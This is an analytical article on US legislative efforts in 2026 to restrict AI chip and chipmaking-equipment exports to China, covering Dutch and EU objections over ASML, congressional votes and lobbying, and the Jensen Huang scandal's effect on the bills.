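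Supporters emphasize this unequal treatment. John Moolenaar promised "a level playing field for U.S. and allied toolmakers" in Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar, Huizenga offer bill to protect America's chip making leadership*. According to ChinaTalk, allied companies may earn as much as a quarter of their income from servicing tools in China. That looks too high for ASML, whose entire Chinese business, including new machines, was only slightly larger. But the complaint about fairness does not depend on the figure, because the American companies cannot compete for that work.

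### From "no comment" to open opposition

The Dutch foreign ministry declined to comment in April. By late June the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was in Washington to lobby against the bill, the second visit by Dutch cabinet members in a short time, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). But in August, TrendForce News' *U.S. May Push Near-Total ASML China Ban* (2026) relayed a Dutch report that the US government was preparing to press the Dutch government to stop nearly all of ASML's equipment sales to China.

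The Dutch government became much blunter once the bill looked likely to pass. In November the foreign ministry called rules that reach across borders "unacceptable between partners", and Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" on 2 December, beside President Emmanuel Macron in Paris (The Hague Insider, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten calls US MATCH Act chip restrictions 'extremely unwise'*, 2026). Two days later he announced a direct appeal to Congress (The Hague Insider, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML*, 2026).

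The European Union sided with the Netherlands. Its trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, voiced serious concerns on 30 November, according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) from People's Daily Online, a Chinese state outlet with an interest in publicizing the dispute. Japan's government declined to comment publicly when the bill appeared.

The Dutch objection is mainly about who decides on the country's export controls. The foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in Beijing that the Netherlands must make its own decisions. That position allows for strict controls, and the country had already restricted some DUV machines in 2023. But Sjoerdsma also said that the restrictions went "far, far too far", so asking more politely for the same rules would probably not have won Dutch support.

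### Would compulsion work?

FDD Action (2026) endorsed the MATCH Act as a way of closing "the allied gap". The gap exists, at least in servicing and in the less advanced immersion machines, but it is harder to know how much harm closing it would do to Chinese chipmaking.

Some experts told ChinaTalk that the machines in China's most advanced factories would stop working within a year without foreign service. ChinaTalk doubted this. ASML and Tokyo Electron hire most of their field engineers in China, who could go to work for the factories directly. Parts would be harder to replace, but a Beijing company makes lasers for lithography machines, and unauthorized suppliers of other parts are common. Chinese etching and deposition tools are already close to good enough for advanced chips, but Chinese lithography tools are not. If ASML's machines did fail, China might not be able to make advanced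 chips for some years.

The 150 days would also give Chinese factories time to stock up on machines and spare parts. The House bill requires officials who extend the deadline to report what they have done to prevent stockpiling, but it has no similar requirement for the first 150 days.

Dassen's warning about faster Chinese competition is plausible but easy to overstate. Since December 2025, Beijing has required chip factories to buy at least half of their equipment from Chinese suppliers, so it was already promoting domestic equipment without the MATCH Act. A cutoff would add to the pressure because factories could no longer buy better Dutch machines. CSIS concludes that the West should sell China more and keep it dependent, which is the argument David Sacks made for selling Nvidia's chips. But that dependence is useful only if the West is prepared to exploit it one day, which would require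 a cutoff much like this one.

The case against the deadline is stronger. New Dutch or Japanese controls would have to go through each country's domestic process, and five months is very short for that. BIS would have to help negotiate them after losing many of its experienced staff and cutting back its contacts with foreign governments. Even a government willing to cooperate could therefore miss the deadline. CSIS goes too far, however, in arguing that the Netherlands and Japan cannot impose controls beyond those agreed in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international export control forum, since both countries introduced national controls in 2023.

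China could also punish the allies for complying. In 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips, partly in response to American pressure. China retaliated, and the resulting shortages shut down Honda plants in Mexico. In April 2026, Beijing combined its legal tools for economic retaliation into a single framework. When reports in July linked the MATCH Act to the defense bill, a Chinese embassy spokesman warned against "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

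The MATCH Act might also raise memory-chip prices for American buyers. CXMT and YMTC rely heavily on ASML's machines, and lower output from the two companies would worsen a shortage that had already raised prices by about 90 percent in the first quarter of 2026. The biggest data-center operators have long-term supply contracts, so the increase would probably reach makers of phones and laptops first.

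Allies have resisted this kind of pressure before. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to resume, and Reagan withdrew the sanctions a few months later. ChinaTalk considers the MATCH Act different because it follows years of negotiation, and because the pipeline affected Europe's energy security, while chipmaking machines are mostly a source of revenue. ChinaTalk also notes that the Dutch and Japanese governments have quietly accepted American jurisdiction when it helped stop smuggling.

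ASML is also less able to defy Washington than the pipeline companies were, because it depends on American parts for the machines it sells everywhere else. It would probably stop the repairs even if the Dutch government objected. The threat has had less effect on the government, which opposed the bill more openly as the bill became more likely to pass. Even so, Sjoerdsma told parliament in November that the cabinet was preparing for it to become law.

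## July to October 2026: the Senate draft, the House vote and the lobbying

The MATCH Act's chances first improved in the summer of 2026, and the Dutch government became more vocal about the bill as its chances grew. On 14 July, news broke that the Senate's defense bill was set to include the MATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act. The scandal around Jensen Huang gave the plan new momentum four months later. By then, senators from both parties had chosen the three bills and persuaded the chair of the Senate Armed Services Committee to take them, but they had not secured a vote.

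### Three bills in one amendment

Roger Wicker, the committee's chair, agreed to put the Chip Security Act into his manager's amendment, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026), and Republicans also accepted the other two bills. In 2025, Wicker had used a manager's amendment to add the GAIN AI Act to the Senate bill. The decision was a sign of broad support among senior senators and the chamber's leaders, according to *Tech* (2026), a news item that the Office of Senator Jim Banks reposted on 15 July.

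Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the package would counter attempts to acquire American technology "legally and illegally" (quoted by Rocco, in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*). AI OVERWATCH would limit legal sales, the Chip Security Act would help catch smugglers, and the MATCH Act would hold back the factories that make Chinese alternatives. The package left out the Remote Access Security Act, which addresses renting and had passed the House in January.

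In July, AI OVERWATCH was in an amendment from Wicker that would change the defense bill only if the Senate adopted it, and the Senate had not agreed to begin debate. Wicker also could not speak for Tim Scott, the chair of the Banking Committee. Banks therefore overstated the act's progress when he announced on 14 July that he had secured a place for it in the bill. So did Mills (2026), who later wrote in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that the Senate had incorporated the act that month.

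### AI OVERWATCH in April and in July

The act had changed since Banks and Warren introduced it. The table compares the April bill published by the U.S. Senate with the July version summarized by Senator Jim Banks's office in *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026).

| | April bill | July version, in Banks's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwells and other chips above the limit | Banned, with no end date | Banned "for 18 months" |
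| What the Commerce Department certifies about American supply | No harm to the defense industry, including its supply of AI chips | No harm to US supply, and no diversion of the world's chip factory capacity |
| What it certifies about the Chinese buyer | Has not supported, does not support and will not support military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities | The sale does not violate existing controls on users and uses |
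| What it certifies about remote access | Nothing separate | The sale does not help unauthorized users gain access |
| What it certifies about the US lead in installed computing power | No harm | Not mentioned |
| Blanket approvals covering many sales | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The certification may still be in the text, since a one-page summary can leave things out. But the looser wording about buyers could matter a good deal. Suppose a Chinese internet company once ran cloud services for a police surveillance project and now wants H200s for a shopping app. Under the April bill, the Commerce Department could not truthfully certify the sale, because the company had supported surveillance. The department would also have had to explain how the license dealt with Chinese laws requiring companies to help the security services. If Banks's summary is accurate, the July version would allow the sale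 as long as no existing rule forbade it.

The January H200 rule requires exporters to make promises, mainly about supply, factory capacity, users and remote access. The July version would require the government to vouch to Congress for much the same things.

The 18 months are harder to interpret. *Tech* described the change as a cut from two years, but in the April bill two years was only the wait between the government's strategy report and any change to the performance thresholds. The July draft may have shortened that wait, in which case the ban would continue until officials acted, or it may have made the ban itself expire automatically.

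Either change would help Trump's officials act before he leaves office on 20 January 2029. If the bill became law on 31 December 2026 with a 24-month wait, the administration could move the thresholds before then only if it delivered the strategy within about three weeks of enactment. With an 18-month wait, it would have until July 2027 to deliver it. If the ban itself lasted 18 months from enactment, it would end in mid-2028, and Trump could then decide on Blackwell sales again.

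Banks presented all this as Trump's own policy. According to the July announcement, the act "codifies" the president's restrictions and would "reinforce President Trump's policy". That description is only partly accurate. The January rule does treat the H200 and the Blackwells differently, and AI OVERWATCH would keep that distinction. But the rule only has officials presume that they will refuse a Blackwell license, and they can decide otherwise. The act would temporarily remove that discretion. The description was still useful to Republican senators, who could vote to limit the president's discretion without appearing to oppose him. In 2025 Banks had similarly called GAIN an America First amendment, but the White House fought it anyway. As of mid-July 2026, the administration had taken no public position on the three bills.

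### The Senate never starts its debate

On 14 July, the Senate voted on whether to take up the defense bill, S. 4784. Leaders needed 60 votes and got 50, with 46 against (U.S. Senate, *Roll Call Vote 119th Congress*, 2026), and no Democrat voted yes.

Democrats objected to the war in Iran. "Trump started this war without authorization, without a strategy, and without an exit," Chuck Schumer told the Senate, as Zengerle reported for Reuters. Tammy Duckworth, an Illinois Democrat, would not support the bill unless it barred the use of its funds for the war, according to Breaking Defense's *Senate Democrats block NDAA amid concerns on Iran war budget topline* (2026). Wicker called the Democrats' blocking of the bill a "new low".

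The vote did not measure support for chip controls. Elizabeth Warren, Jeanne Shaheen and Catherine Cortez Masto, all sponsors of AI OVERWATCH, voted against taking up the bill that was supposed to include it. So did Schumer and Andy Kim, who were sponsoring the MATCH Act. John Thune, the majority leader, was the only Republican to vote no. He did so because Senate rules allow only a senator on the winning side to ask for the vote to be held again. He made that request the same day, according to the Senate's Periodical Press Gallery.

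Without a debate, Wicker could not offer the manager's amendment. A separate amendment that Banks and Warren had filed on 13 July was also held up. The official list on govinfo includes it without a description. By late September, Roll Call was describing the whole bill as stalled until after the November elections. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke could still compare the House's bill only with the Armed Services Committee's version. The full Senate had not yet voted on S. 4784 or any of the chip measures.

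The measures' prospects were probably better than this suggested, although they were formally in a weaker position than GAIN, which had been part of a bill that the Senate passed. The final bill would need 60 votes for debate in a Senate with 53 Republicans, so the negotiators had to find at least seven Democrats. Leading Democrats wanted the chip measures, and dropping them would make those votes harder to get.

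### The House passes its bill by four votes

In late June, 14 Republicans joined the Democrats to keep the House bill off the floor because of a dispute over the SAVE America Act, a Republican elections bill, Breaking Defense reported. House leaders tried again in July, and the House passed the bill, H.R. 8800, by 216 votes to 212. Six Democrats voted for it, according to WTKS's *House Passes $1.1 Trillion Defense Policy Bill* (2026). The House had passed its previous defense bill by a margin of 35 votes, compared with four for this one.

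Brian Mast and Bill Huizenga had submitted their versions of AI OVERWATCH and the Chip Security Act in late June, but the House had to make an amendment in order and then adopt it before it became part of the bill, and it is unclear whether either measure passed both steps. News coverage of the House vote focused on other issues. WTKS covered the war, military cooperation with Israel, dismissals of senior officers and the right to repair equipment. *House-passed defense bill includes controversial US-Israel tech measure* (Ioanes, 2026) concentrated on the Israeli provisions. In September, Roll Call described the chip bills as part of Wicker's Senate amendment.

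The 216 votes for H.R. 8800 would not be a fair measure of support for chip provisions even if the bill had included them. Most Democrats on the House Foreign Affairs Committee had voted for AI OVERWATCH in January, but most House Democrats voted against the defense bill in July.

### Beijing's protest and Xi's visit

Within days of the July news, Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, said that the defense bill was a domestic American matter but that Beijing would "firmly reject" adding "negative content about China" to it, according to Chow. Liu told the United States to stop "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology. The Chinese government had warned in an earlier statement, quoted by Roll Call, that such measures would disrupt the global chip industry.

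These protests are more convincing about chipmaking equipment than about chips. China still depends on foreign equipment, so the MATCH Act would hurt it badly. But Beijing had spent much of the year discouraging Chinese companies from buying H200s, which weakens its argument for free trade in Nvidia's products. There is no sign that the embassy's statement changed any votes in Congress, and to the sponsors, Chinese opposition was more a reason to support the restrictions than to drop them.

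Democrats raised the subject again around Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in late September. On 22 September, Warren wrote to Trump asking him to confirm that Huang would not take part in the talks. According to Mills, Warren's office also noted that Huang had refused to testify publicly under oath. At a press conference with Schumer and Kim the next day, Warren said that Huang should be "nowhere near the negotiating table" and that Congress should set export policy by law instead of leaving it to the administration, China and technology executives. Huang and Lisa Su, the chief executive of AMD, attended the state dinner for Xi, though this does not show that either took part in negotiations.

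Schumer accused Trump of "handing China the technology it needs to win the AI race" and demanded votes on the chip export bills. The demand was slightly awkward for the Democrats because their own blockade was holding up the defense bill. But Republicans could have brought those bills to the floor separately, and Schumer pointed out that the president "could take action today" without a new law.

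White House spokesperson Kush Desai replied that Democrats had done nothing when the Biden administration let critical technology leave the country, and that Trump had built "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history". The second claim is hard to reconcile with the H200 rule, which loosened a Biden-era restriction. Desai did not threaten to veto the chip bills or ask Congress to drop them, whereas in September 2025 David Sacks was already urging senators to take GAIN out.

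### The companies turn to the White House

The industry's main public effort was a 3 September letter to congressional leaders from groups led by the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google. The groups asked Congress to keep the Chip Security Act out of the defense bill, writing that "merely creating the impression of deepening U.S. government control" over American technology was harmful. They also argued that the MATCH Act would undermine diplomacy.

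The point about impressions is stronger than it may seem. When China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in 2025 over alleged back doors, it cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking among its reasons. A customer in Brazil or Saudi Arabia might react the same way to a tracking law, whatever engineers said about it. But the same argument would count against almost any export control, because almost all of them create an impression of government control. The argument also weakened in November, when Nvidia announced its own tracking requirements.

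Trade groups for the major AI companies and their suppliers were fighting the bills, but Roll Call, citing Axios, named Anthropic as the notable exception among those companies. Membership in a trade group is also weak evidence of a company's view of a particular bill, and the news item that Banks's office reposted reported that the lobbying differed for each of the three bills.

According to Mills, Politico reported on 29 September that Nvidia and AMD had stepped up their contacts with the White House and senior Commerce Department officials in the preceding weeks. The companies wanted officials to ask lawmakers to remove or soften the provisions, including AI OVERWATCH. Huang was expected at the White House that day to discuss AI with Trump and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House.

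This was a sensible strategy, because White House pressure had helped remove GAIN the year before. It also suggests that the administration was not yet opposing the chip provisions as hard as it had in 2025, since Nvidia would otherwise have had less reason to plead for help at the end of September.

### Huawei and the case for selling

Nvidia and AMD mainly argue that broad restrictions make China build its own chips faster, while American companies lose a large market. In their account, a Chinese cloud company that cannot buy from Nvidia buys from Huawei, which spends the money on better chips and software and eventually competes with Nvidia in other countries too. Mills calls this argument plausible and notes that it also suits both companies' commercial interests.

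Market shares seem to support it, but Huawei's share could grow without Huawei making more chips. The research firm Bernstein projected that Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market would fall from about 40 percent in 2025 to about 8 percent by the end of 2026, and that Huawei's would reach about 50 percent. In a hypothetical market of 100 chips in 2025, Nvidia sells 40, Huawei 33 and other companies 27. If Nvidia's sales then fall to 5 and the others' stay the same, the total falls to 65. Nvidia's share is then about 8 percent and Huawei's about 51 percent, close to both of Bernstein's forecasts, with no increase in Huawei's output. Huawei probably did increase its output in 2026, but the percentages can't show by how much.

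Joe Khawam's estimate from earlier in the year is more useful for judging output. It implies that all Chinese factories together, including Huawei's suppliers, would make the equivalent of around 450,000 H200s in 2026. If those factories are already making every advanced chip they can, extra orders will lengthen Huawei's waiting list long before they increase production. The supply of chipmaking machines limits output, above all the supply of the lithography machines that China can barely make itself.

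The H200 offers a rough test of the companies' argument because the United States loosened a restriction on that chip. If American limits had driven Chinese buyers to Huawei, some of them should have come back, but few did. Nvidia said the licenses granted in May had not attracted much interest, and H200 sales in China brought in less than 1 percent of its data-center revenue in the second quarter. The trial was short, the chip was aging, and Beijing was pressing companies to buy Chinese chips, so the result mainly reflects Beijing's policy. That also weakens Nvidia's case, because if the Chinese government has decided to replace American chips whether or not it can buy them, selling more of them will not change that decision.

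Nvidia could answer that American controls caused that decision in the first place. There is something to this. Mills attributes Huawei's rise both to controls that have tightened since 2019 and to Beijing's deliberate shift toward domestic suppliers, and nobody can rerun those years without the controls. As an argument against new limits in 2026 it is weaker, because the damage would already be done. (It should also trouble supporters of the bills a little. Putting more conditions on H200 sales gains them little if hardly anyone in China is buying H200s.)

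No one has tested whether Beijing would let companies buy Blackwell chips freely. Chinese companies clearly want Nvidia's best products, since they rent them abroad and smugglers bring them in. In late September, China's industry ministry reportedly asked companies including ByteDance and Alibaba how many of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 chips they planned to buy. Beijing seems more interested in limiting its dependence on American chips than in ending it immediately. The April version of AI OVERWATCH would probably not cover the RTX Pro 5500, a chip for professional workstations, because the bill exempts chips that are not designed or marketed for data centers.

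Supporters of controls answer the companies by pointing to the MATCH Act, which Rocco presents as a way to stop China from building up production that could cancel out the benefits of the chip limits. Chip limits send customers to Huawei, and the MATCH Act's equipment limits would keep Huawei from serving all of them. The two bills therefore depend on each other more than their sponsors usually admit. If the negotiators kept AI OVERWATCH but dropped the MATCH Act to placate the Dutch, Nvidia's warning would be much more persuasive.

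The two sides are also concerned with different time periods. FDD Action (2026) endorsed AI OVERWATCH, arguing that American chips must never power AI systems that support China's military and intelligence services. That danger would begin as soon as the chips were running. Nvidia and AMD worry about a stronger Huawei in the longer run. Both could be right, but sales would add to China's computing power immediately, while any resulting slowdown at Huawei would come later and, judging by the H200, might not come at all. That favors the supporters of controls, unless the next few years matter much less than later ones.

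The April bill would have ordered the government to study the question in its strategy report and to estimate, as far as possible, what AI capabilities China would have if it relied only on Chinese chips made with Chinese machines. But the ban on Blackwells would have taken effect as soon as the bill became law, before the government had delivered the study.

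## November 2026: the Huang scandal and the shift in Congress

Around the start of November 2026, before the Senate had begun debating its defense bill, news outlets reported that Jensen Huang had been in a relationship with a woman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. Huang resigned from Nvidia on 12 November. The same day, the Speaker of the House said a consensus was forming in Congress on limiting China's access to chips. Huang returned to his job eleven days later because President Trump had vouched for him.

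### What Huang admitted and what others suspect

Jensen Huang admitted on 8 November that he had had an affair. News reports identified the woman as Alice Huang, according to Mollenkamp's *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* (2026). She is a former executive of Megaspeed, a company in Singapore that buys Nvidia's chips. Four days later, the Associated Press could not independently confirm the reports (*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns*, 2026). By 23 November, Nvidia's board was itself referring to an affair with Alice Huang, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Board Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Pressure* (2026), so there is little doubt about the relationship.

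US authorities suspect that Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. They also suspect Megaspeed of helping China obtain restricted AI chips. Megaspeed said on 12 November that it takes its duty to obey US export law "extremely seriously", and by late November the Justice Department was leading a criminal investigation involving the company. Either suspicion could be true without the other.

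Neither suspicion, even if correct, would show that Jensen Huang leaked secrets or knew of any smuggling. AsiaOne's *US lawmakers push China chip rules after Nvidia CEO allegations* (2026) reported that Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe the affair had compromised national security or the company's secrets. The board was still investigating, though, and had an interest in reaching that conclusion. Chuck Schumer, the Senate minority leader, cited reports that officials had briefed Trump on the relationship a year earlier. That would put the briefing close to Trump's December 2025 decision to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China.

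### Eleven days away from Nvidia

Huang also gave up his board seat when he resigned, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026). Colette Kress, the finance chief, became interim chief executive, and Nvidia's shares fell more than 10 percent in premarket trading. The resignation is weak evidence for the spying allegation, because The New York Times had reported the evening before that Huang had also had an affair with an Nvidia executive who reported to him, and many boards would part with a chief executive over that alone.

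The board at first rejected Huang's offer to return, then changed its mind within days, according to *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026). Over the weekend of 21 and 22 November, Vice President JD Vance worked to get the directors assurances that the administration did not consider Huang a threat to national security and that he was not facing criminal charges. On Monday, they voted unanimously to reinstate him. "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," Trump told CNBC.

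Trump also said the attorney general had confirmed there was no evidence that Huang broke the law, according to Orton (2026), in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*. This was not a full clearance, because several inquiries were still open. A committee of Nvidia's directors was examining whether a foreign intelligence service had targeted Huang, and the Securities and Exchange Commission was looking into whether Nvidia had misled investors. Trump told the company to keep investigating its own compliance with export controls, and he did not vouch for where its chips had ended up, which is the problem the Chip Security Act is meant to address.

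### The demands in Congress

On 9 November Elizabeth Warren and Jim Banks, the Senate sponsors of the AI OVERWATCH Act, called on Congress to pass "key bills like the AI Overwatch Act in the NDAA", The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (2026) reported. They had already objected to Nvidia's China business, and in March had asked the Commerce Department to suspend or reconsider the company's export licenses. Bill Foster, a sponsor of the Chip Security Act, wrote that it was "time to get it across the finish line". On 10 November Schumer asked Congress to pass both bills and the MATCH Act. John Moolenaar, the chair of the House China committee, said the defense bill should include limits on chip exports.

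By 12 November, lawmakers were pressing for at least four bills, according to Reuters. The fourth was the Remote Access Security Act, which the House had passed in January and senators had left out of their July package. An anonymous Senate aide told Reuters that Republicans in Congress were keen to attach new chip restrictions to the defense bill. Their support mattered because the White House had kept the GAIN AI Act out of the previous year's bill largely by lobbying Republicans. But this was one aide's summary, and the article did not report the aide's view on which of the four bills Republicans wanted or how strict they should be.

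The leaders' own positions varied a good deal.

| | Role | What he asked for by 12 November | Chip bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mike Johnson | Speaker of the House | Limits on China's access to advanced chips | Named none |
| John Thune | Senate majority leader | A Senate investigation of Huang's possible influence on AI and chip policy | Named none |
| Chuck Schumer | Senate minority leader | Answers about what Trump knew, and new laws | AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH |
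| Hakeem Jeffries | House minority leader | A classified briefing for members | Named none |
| Brian Mast | Chair, House Foreign Affairs | Interviews with Huang and Nvidia's general counsel, and a hearing with the head of BIS | Wrote the House version of AI OVERWATCH |
| Tim Scott | Chair, Senate Banking | Hearings with Huang and the commerce secretary | Named none |

Among the four party leaders, only Schumer had asked for specific bills. Thune cautiously supported an investigation, telling reporters that it "would make sense" given the national security interests involved, but that it would be "wrong" to make assumptions about how close Huang and Trump were.

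The positions of the armed services chairs, who would negotiate the final text, are less clear. In July, Roger Wicker had accepted the three Senate bills for his amendment. Mike Rogers, his House counterpart, had steered a defense bill through the House, but there was no clear sign that it included them. Reuters quoted neither man in its account of the push on 12 November.

Given Mast's position and his committee's approval of all four bills, the negotiators could expect the committee's consent. They still needed Scott's consent in the Senate, and so far he had only sent out invitations to hearings.

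### Johnson's "developing consensus"

On 12 November, the day Huang resigned, Speaker Johnson told reporters at the Capitol that export controls on chips to China had "been a big issue around here". He said he favored limiting China's access to the technology and thought "there's a developing consensus in Congress that is an important position to take". His remarks attracted attention because a Speaker can help keep a measure out of the bill's final text.

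He described a "developing" consensus on the aim of limiting China's access to AI chips. In the remarks Reuters reported, he did not promise to put any bill into the NDAA or say whether he wanted a ban, a notice requirement or tracking. A White House official who opposed all four bills could have agreed with him, since the January H200 rule also limits China's access.

Even so, Johnson had moved closer to the sponsors, at least in public. Six weeks after he was due to discuss AI with Trump and Huang at the White House, he endorsed the purpose of provisions that Nvidia wanted removed or softened. In 2025, White House staff had called his deputy, Steve Scalise, to ask for opposition to GAIN. If they had made a similar call in November 2026, they would have been asking House leaders to work against something the Speaker had just called important.

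### Distrust of the Commerce Department

The scandal also hurt Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. A growing number of lawmakers criticized him because the administration had refused to add dozens of Chinese companies to a major trade blacklist and because they doubted that the government was properly overseeing Nvidia's exports. Two people told Reuters that senior White House officials were discussing whether to push him out. Scott asked him to testify on 10 December.

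All four bills would rely on Lutnick's department, but this criticism affects them unequally. AI OVERWATCH would leave the department no choice about Blackwells. A reluctant secretary could waive the Chip Security Act's location checks with some effort, and could simply not use the power in the Remote Access Security Act. A lawmaker who thinks the department has been lax therefore has a strong reason to want the Blackwell ban and much less reason to expect results from the remote access bill. The usual objection to a ban, that experts at Commerce need room to adapt, is also harder to make while Congress is questioning those experts' work.

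### How well the bills fit the Megaspeed case

Only two of the four bills address the kind of conduct at issue in the case. The Chip Security Act might reveal that a Singaporean buyer's chips had gone missing, and the Remote Access Security Act could cover chips that the buyer kept but rented to Chinese companies. Of these two, the July package included only the Chip Security Act.

AI OVERWATCH would probably not have applied to Megaspeed's purchases, because the company is headquartered in Singapore. BIS would have had to tell Congress about its orders only if officials treated it as a Chinese company. The MATCH Act is about chip factories. So the bill that Warren and Banks singled out would do little to address the suspected smuggling.

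Their argument is stronger for legal sales. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, treated a suspicion as fact when he said Congress needed to know how much "the Chinese spy" had influenced Huang's request to sell advanced chips to China. Moolenaar asked a similar question and called Huang "one of the strongest proponents for not having export controls". Any lawmakers who had become less worried about H200s because they trusted Huang's judgment now had a reason to reconsider.

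But the large sums Nvidia stood to earn in China are enough to explain Huang's position without any hidden influence. AMD, which had no part in the scandal, lobbied for much the same thing. The argument that controls push Chinese buyers toward Huawei is also no stronger or weaker than it was in October. Lawmakers could reasonably discount Huang's personal assurances about Chinese military use, but the scandal gave them no new evidence about how the chips would be used in China.

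Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* went beyond the scandal and connected the push in Congress with Ukraine's discovery in August of a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer module, inside a new Russian cruise missile. That is a real failure of export control, but the bills would have done little about it. The summer versions of the two bills that restrict chip exports covered only data-center chips. US law already forbids exports to Russia for military use, and Nvidia said the modules were available on resale markets.

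### After the reinstatement

Trump's success in getting Huang reinstated seems to have hardened opinion in Congress. Schumer said it "underscores the need for Congress to act". Tom Cotton, the Republican who leads the Senate version of the Chip Security Act, called the controversy over Nvidia and Megaspeed "just the tip of the iceberg" and said he had warned the administration from the start about smuggling and remote access. Nash (2026) reported in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* that by 29 November lawmakers from both parties had called for Congress to pass the act. Nash also reported that the Commerce Department had restricted seven Asian companies, and that documents showed the administration had approved huge chip sales to Chinese companies.

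Kevin Cramer, a North Dakota Republican on the Banking Committee, told Politico that "Chairman Elizabeth Warren" and a number of the committee's Republicans would "put the screws to these people" even if Republican interest in the bill faded under pressure from Trump. He was more equivocal than his language suggested, because he thought the pressure might work.

Talking Points Memo wrote on 24 November that tighter controls might pass with a veto-proof majority. If the controls were part of the NDAA, overriding a veto would require two-thirds of the votes in each chamber for the whole defense bill. The fiscal 2026 act passed with more than that, 74 percent in the House and 79 percent in the Senate. But the House had passed its fiscal 2027 bill in July by only 216 votes to 212. With the same turnout, an override would take 286 votes, 70 more than the bill received, and most of those would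 have to come from Democrats who had voted against it. Strong chip measures might help persuade them, though they also had objections unrelated to chips.

Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, thought a veto was unlikely in any case. He told Marketplace in *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump wanted more defense spending and continued funding for the war in Iran, so he would have to sign the defense bill with almost anything in it. That prediction is too confident, because the NDAA authorizes spending without providing the money, and Trump vetoed one in 2020. The White House had also gotten rid of GAIN without a veto.

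On 3 December, a month into the scandal, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, gave Marketplace a more cautious forecast of up to a 65 percent chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass. He expected a bargain in which Trump kept Huang at Nvidia and Congress got more control over chip exports.

### The election and the calendar

Democrats had won the midterm elections on 3 November and were due to take control of Congress in January. Analysts quoted in The Star's *How Nvidia CEO’s troubles, US midterms may tighten China chip curbs* (2026) expected the Democratic gains and the scandal to revive efforts to limit China's access to AI infrastructure.

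The most immediate effect was a deadline, because bills that have not become law when a Congress ends have to start again, as the Remote Access Security Act had already done once. When Johnson spoke, 52 days remained before the new Congress would begin on 3 January 2027, including Thanksgiving and Christmas. A separate chip bill had almost no chance of getting Senate floor time before then, so the sponsors needed the defense bill. The short schedule also helped opponents of a provision, because negotiators tend to drop whatever they can't settle in time. GAIN had disappeared from the text in the first days of December 2025.

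The election also made it riskier for Nvidia if the restrictions failed. In 2025 the company could expect a Republican Congress not to press the matter hard once GAIN was gone. By late 2026 it could expect Warren to lead the Banking Committee within weeks, with the power to call hearings and write a new bill. The July version of AI OVERWATCH, with its 18-month limit and its path for H200 sales, might look tolerable by comparison. The threat was limited, since Trump could still veto whatever Democrats passed in 2027. Democrats could have waited and written something stricter, but that would have left Blackwell sales to the administration's discretion for months, and Republican sponsors such as Mast and Moolenaar would lose their chairmanships in the meantime.

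### How much of this the scandal caused

Much of what the bills needed was already in place before November, including the July package, wide margins in the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Senate Republicans' need for Democratic votes.

The White House had also changed its approach. In November 2025, officials had told lawmakers to oppose GAIN outright. In 2026, the White House had not publicly opposed the measures over the summer, and in late October, when the story about Huang was at most a few days old, officials gave congressional staff feedback on them, according to The Information's *Nvidia’s Next Headache*. That feedback may have consisted entirely of objections, so it doesn't prove consent, but it suggests that officials thought some version might survive.

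Most of the people who spoke up had backed chip restrictions before the scandal, including Warren, Banks, Schumer, Moolenaar, Foster, Mast and Cotton. The more notable additions were Johnson and, more loosely, Thune and Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Guthrie told Reuters that his committee would "have to act" once the FBI's investigation moved forward, which committed him to very little. There is no sign that many ordinary members changed sides. But party leaders decide what goes into the defense bill, so a small shift among them can matter more than dozens of new cosponsors.

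The scandal's largest effect was probably to make helping Nvidia politically riskier for the White House. Chris MacKenzie, whose group Americans for Responsible Innovation campaigns for the bills, said on 9 November that the remaining hurdle was "getting the White House onboard", and that siding with Nvidia against Congress would now hurt it politically. He had an interest in saying so, but he was probably right. In 2025 officials could present their opposition to GAIN as trade policy, but a year later the same opposition would have looked like a favor to the president's friend, whose conduct the FBI was examining. The White House did not comment on the bills that week. The Information Technology Industry Council, which had lobbied against them in September, declined to discuss Nvidia's situation.

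Without the scandal, Nvidia's lobbying in September might still have turned the White House against the bills, as it had helped do with GAIN. The scandal therefore more plausibly protected an existing plan than created a new majority. It may also have expanded the plan, since lawmakers were now pressing for the remote access bill as well as the three bills in the July package.

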